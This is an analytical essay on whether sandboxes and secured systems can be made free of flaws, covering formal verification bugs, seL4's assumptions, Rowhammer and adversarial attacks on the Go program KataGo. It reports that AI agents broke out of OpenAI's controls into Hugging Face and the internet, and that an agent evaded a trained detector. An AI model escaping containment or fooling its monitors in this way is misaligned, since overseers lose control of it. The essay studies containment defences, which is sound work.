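The developers of a physics engine accept some errors on purpose. Coarse time steps, for example, saved computing time and did no harm until Cheney's soft robots evolved to exploit them. A programmer who writes a permission check has no such reason to let a few unauthorized users through, so the check should contain fewer flaws than the simulator. The 2026 cases weaken this contrast only slightly. OpenAI's staff did trade security for convenience when they gave all their agents one login to the package store, but that was a decision about how to run the store, and the flaws in its code were apparently ordinary mistakes.

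Software that guards something valuable has usually faced fuzzers, paid testers and criminals for years, and its owners have repaired the easy flaws. Most of the simulators had no such history. The difference is smallest in the 2026 cases, where OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product. But a product can be used for years without being attacked much, and nobody has reported how much hostile testing the affected parts of Artifactory had received.

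Training environments also tend to allow more actions than defended systems do. A hide-and-seek agent could push or grab almost anything in its arena, and GenProg's programs could delete files unrelated to their task. The owner of a hardened system tries to allow outsiders only a few operations. The July intrusion is consistent with this difference. The agents got into Hugging Face through a part of it that has to accept strangers' files, and OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that tried to connect to the internet directly.

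However, a small interface limits what an attacker can do in one step much more than what they can do in many steps. A Go player can only place a stone on one of 361 points or pass, but there are more than 10²⁵ possible sequences of ten moves from an empty board. The owner of a system with a small interface still has to worry about unusual combinations of permitted steps.

Owners of secured systems also keep repairing them. Suppose developers introduce *a* new flaws a year, and each flaw survives for T years on average before someone finds and repairs it. In the long run, the average number of open flaws is

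N = a · T

With ten new flaws a year and an average life of two years, there are 20 for an attacker to find. If the owners repair flaws twice as fast, there are ten. Faster repair can make the number small, but as long as repair takes any time, the number reaches zero only if the developers stop adding flaws, either by writing perfect code or by leaving finished code alone.

The July events fit this model. OpenAI did repair the package store, but other flaws were still open, and agents soon reached the internet again. OpenAI also reported the flaws it found in Artifactory to JFrog, so the agents' search reduced the time other attackers might have had to use them.

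### Can enough care remove every flaw?

After the intrusion, one commenter objected to comparing software to a lock. Anyone patient enough can pick a mechanical lock, because its parts need some play to move and a lockpicker can feel that play. No law of nature guarantees such an opening in software. A hacker gets in through a code path that should be closed, and a programmer can close it by adding a check. Every project starts with no code and therefore no flaws. Developers add the paths one at a time, so with enough effort they could close all the unwanted ones. The commenter concluded that a perfect sandbox is possible but extremely hard to build.

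This is logically correct. If "always" in premise 2 means "necessarily", the premise is false for the same reason as Branwen's claim that backdoors must exist. That leaves the practical claim that developers of useful systems rarely manage to close every path.

The commenter also claimed that every purely software break-in in history exploited a missing check, except those that used stolen or guessed passwords. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because after almost any break-in somebody can describe a check that would have stopped it, but the programmer could not necessarily have known beforehand which check to write.

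The most thorough way to find out is formal verification. Developers write a specification of what the program must do and what they assume about its environment. They then construct a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, and a computer checks every step. A proof can cover every possible input, not only the ones testers try. This comes close to Arbital's standard for a security engineer, which is a design that withstands *all* attacks. But the proof applies to T′, the environment as the developers describe it, and the program has to run in T, the actual environment.

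### Bugs in systems with proofs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service can continue when one server crashes. The servers keep the copies consistent by following a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. Protocols are hard to program correctly, and the researchers confirmed that even mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs.

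They spent more than eight months reading the code of the three systems and testing them with lost messages, duplicated messages and disk errors. They found no protocol bugs at all, but 16 bugs elsewhere:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
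| Tools that check the proofs | 3 | A fault in the tool could make it accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require servers to ignore repeated requests |

IronFleet's developers and Fonseca and colleagues disagreed about the last example. IronFleet's servers did ignore repeated requests, but the proof did not cover this protection. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the protection part of the guarantee. A user could still have wrongly assumed that the proof covered it.

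One crash in Verdi occurred in code that a tool had generated from the verified part. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran a function to list the requests the first had missed. The function ran out of stack memory, a limited working space that programs use while they run, and the server running it crashed. The proof covered what the function computes but not the memory it needs. In the notation used earlier, the developers had left the stack out of s, the part of the state they had in mind, although the program depended on it.

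At least one of the bugs was also a vulnerability. Verdi's unverified code did not properly separate commands from the data inside them, so a client could make the server run several commands by sending what looked like one. This kind of flaw is familiar, and the proof could not rule it out because it was in the code that passed requests to the verified part.

The study is good evidence for the practical version of premise 2. The developers took far more care than most, but they were still wrong about some of the system's surroundings. The objection about code paths is also partly right, because the same care had apparently removed every bug from the hardest part of the system.

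The study is much weaker evidence about break-ins. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, which can stop a service without letting anyone take it over. Three prototypes are also too few to show how common such gaps are in finished products. IronFleet had the least unverified code and no bugs in its connecting code, though all three bugs in the checking tools were in the tools it used. The bugs were concentrated in components that were typically a few hundred lines long. The researchers built a set of tests for those components that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, so defenders who know where proofs tend to fail can search there too.

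### What the seL4 proofs leave out

The seL4 microkernel is a more mature verified system. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls what every other program on the machine can reach. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a kernel with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembler, the low-level code that corresponds directly to a processor's instructions. They proved that the C code meets its specification, assuming that the compiler, assembler code, hardware and startup code were correct.

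The seL4 developers have since shortened the list of assumptions. On some types of processor, they verify the compiler's output, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The developers say the proofs also imply that the kernel is free of several common kinds of error, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Not every proof applies to every type of processor.

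seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what users still have to take on trust. This includes about 340 lines of assembler on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and a badly behaved one could overwrite the kernel. The hardware also has to work as the formal model predicts and stay within its operating conditions. If the hardware is faulty, or a cosmic ray changes the contents of memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. The evolved radio also depended on physical effects that a designer's description would have left out.

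seL4's proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that there are no side channels outside its model, but its developers openly acknowledge that some exist. In practice, the proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not information that leaks through timing. An attacker might be able to use these leaks, as Luo's agents used timing leaks in processor caches.

seL4 argues that its assumptions are an advantage, since a user can examine a small number of specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. The argument is sound for the kernel, but most of what people want to protect runs on top of it. A proof about the kernel does not show that a web application checks its users' permissions, or that an employee will keep a password secret. As far as anyone has reported, the agents in the 2026 cases did not face a verified kernel, so those cases tell us nothing about how well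 one would hold up.

Premise 3 is therefore true but less useful than it looks. A verified kernel is a built system, and its designers' model of the world is incomplete. But they have excluded most of the errors an attacker would normally look for, and most of the remaining gaps are in places they have listed.

### The dispute over Rowhammer

Rowhammer is an attack on one of those hardware assumptions. Computer memory stores bits as small electric charges packed closely together in rows. If a program accesses the same rows rapidly and repeatedly, it can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, including bits that belong to another program. Cosmic rays can also flip bits, but a Rowhammer attacker can choose roughly where the flips happen. If a flipped bit helps to record who may use a piece of memory, the attacker can gain access that the software was supposed to deny.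 The software isn't missing a check, so the code-path objection does not cover this attack.

A pseudonymous critic who has worked for years on hardware and software systems argues that people are too quick to cite Rowhammer as proof that all security is hopeless. The attacker has to run code on the target machine, know its exact hardware and operating system, and know which bits are worth flipping. The attack can take from minutes to days, and random damage would usually crash the machine. Defenders can defeat it by quickly checking memory for errors or by having three separate computers vote on every result. A satellite or other safety-critical machine may run only fixed code from read-only memory, so the attacker can't run the code the attack needs. Eight years after the discovery of Rowhammer, the critic knew of dozens of demonstrations but no real attack.

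More recent research confirms some of these conditions and weakens others. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google used Rowhammer to take full control of an ordinary desktop computer in under two minutes, even though its DDR5 memory had built-in protection against such attacks. The same year, researchers in Toronto flipped bits in the memory of a type of graphics card used to run AI models. Newer hardware can therefore still be vulnerable, and the attack doesn't have to take hours. But both teams ran their own code on the target and had studied its memory closely beforehand, as the critic's conditions require.

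These conditions protect some targets much more than others. They rule out an attack on a satellite that never runs outside code, but cloud companies let paying customers run their own programs. In July, OpenAI's agents ran code on machines at Modal and Hugging Face. Having to know the hardware may also hinder a capable AI less than a person. Luo's agents attacked processors without being told the processors' unpublished rules, though this result may not carry over from caches to memory chips.

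The absence of known attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. As the critic points out, attackers usually have easier options, such as persuading someone to install malicious software. They have little reason to use Rowhammer while those work. A superhuman attacker facing a target without easy openings would have more reason to try Rowhammer, and there have been few opportunities to observe an attacker in that position.

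The critic concedes that a system that has to read whatever strangers send is harder to protect, and sketches a design for one. A group of machines inspects incoming traffic for signs of a dangerous AI. Each can report to a central supervisor only through a simple, separate device that sends alerts in one fixed format. An intruder who took over an inspecting machine could fake or suppress alerts, but could not send the supervisor anything else.

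The July intruders would have gained much less from machines built this way than from Hugging Face's, which stored powerful credentials. The design limits what an intruder gains whether they break into the first machine through Rowhammer or a missing check. The supervisor and the reporting device still have to work correctly, but they are simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

### Go programs whose defenders responded

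In research on the Go program KataGo, unlike in most of the simulator cases, defenders responded to attacks and the attackers then tried again. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it.

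The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. Training it took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result.

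Repeating the training produced a different exploit. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 95.7 percent of games against the version with the added rule, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Neither adversary played Go well, and amateurs could beat both. Human experts could learn the ring trick and use it to beat several leading Go programs.

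KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was to alternate between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. These are the results when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move:

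| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A transformer network | 78% |

All three adversaries won with some form of the ring trick. Another adversary found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91 percent of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

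The defences gave some protection. The program that had gone through nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. One new adversary beat it in 81 percent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that, in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The defenders still lost because the attackers could respond to the final defence and needed only one variation that worked.

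A newer defence seemed to do better, but on an easier test. In the 2025 paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two types of network and reduced the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. They used 24 existing games from Wang's adversary and did not train a new adversary against their program. The result does not show that the mixed network is secure, because Tseng and colleagues had already shown that a program can resist an old attack and lose to a new one.

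KataGo's developer explained why the weakness persisted in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng's team. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and rings are rare in such games. They also come in an enormous number of variations, differing for example in size and in the stones inside them. A person who understands one ring can deal with most others, but KataGo's network does not generalize well enough from the rings it was trained on.

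This is also why a learned Go player is a poor stand-in for engineered software. KataGo's judgement of a ring is spread over millions of parameters, and its developer can't correct one of them to make it judge every ring correctly. He has to supply examples and hope that the network generalizes from them. A programmer who finds that a permission check is missing can add one that covers every customer and order, and can sometimes prove that it works.

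The first repair to KataGo was of this second kind. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule against early passing directly into the program, and they confirmed that the later adversary never won by the passing trick. New adversaries got around the repairs that depended on further training, and those are the best-known failures of a defence.

Wang's adversaries also made only legal moves, and won because KataGo misjudged the position. A web server can make mistakes too, but its security does not normally depend on judging an opponent's plans well. The frozen copies of KataGo could not change during an attack, whereas a server's owner can update it or disconnect an intruder.

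The comparison is closer for the parts of a defended system that are trained models, such as Hugging Face's monitoring or the classifiers that AI developers use to block dangerous requests. Luo's agent evaded a trained detector after practising against it, much as Wang's adversaries practised against KataGo. Retraining the detector might stop that agent, but judging from the Go results, a newly trained attacker would probably find another way past it.
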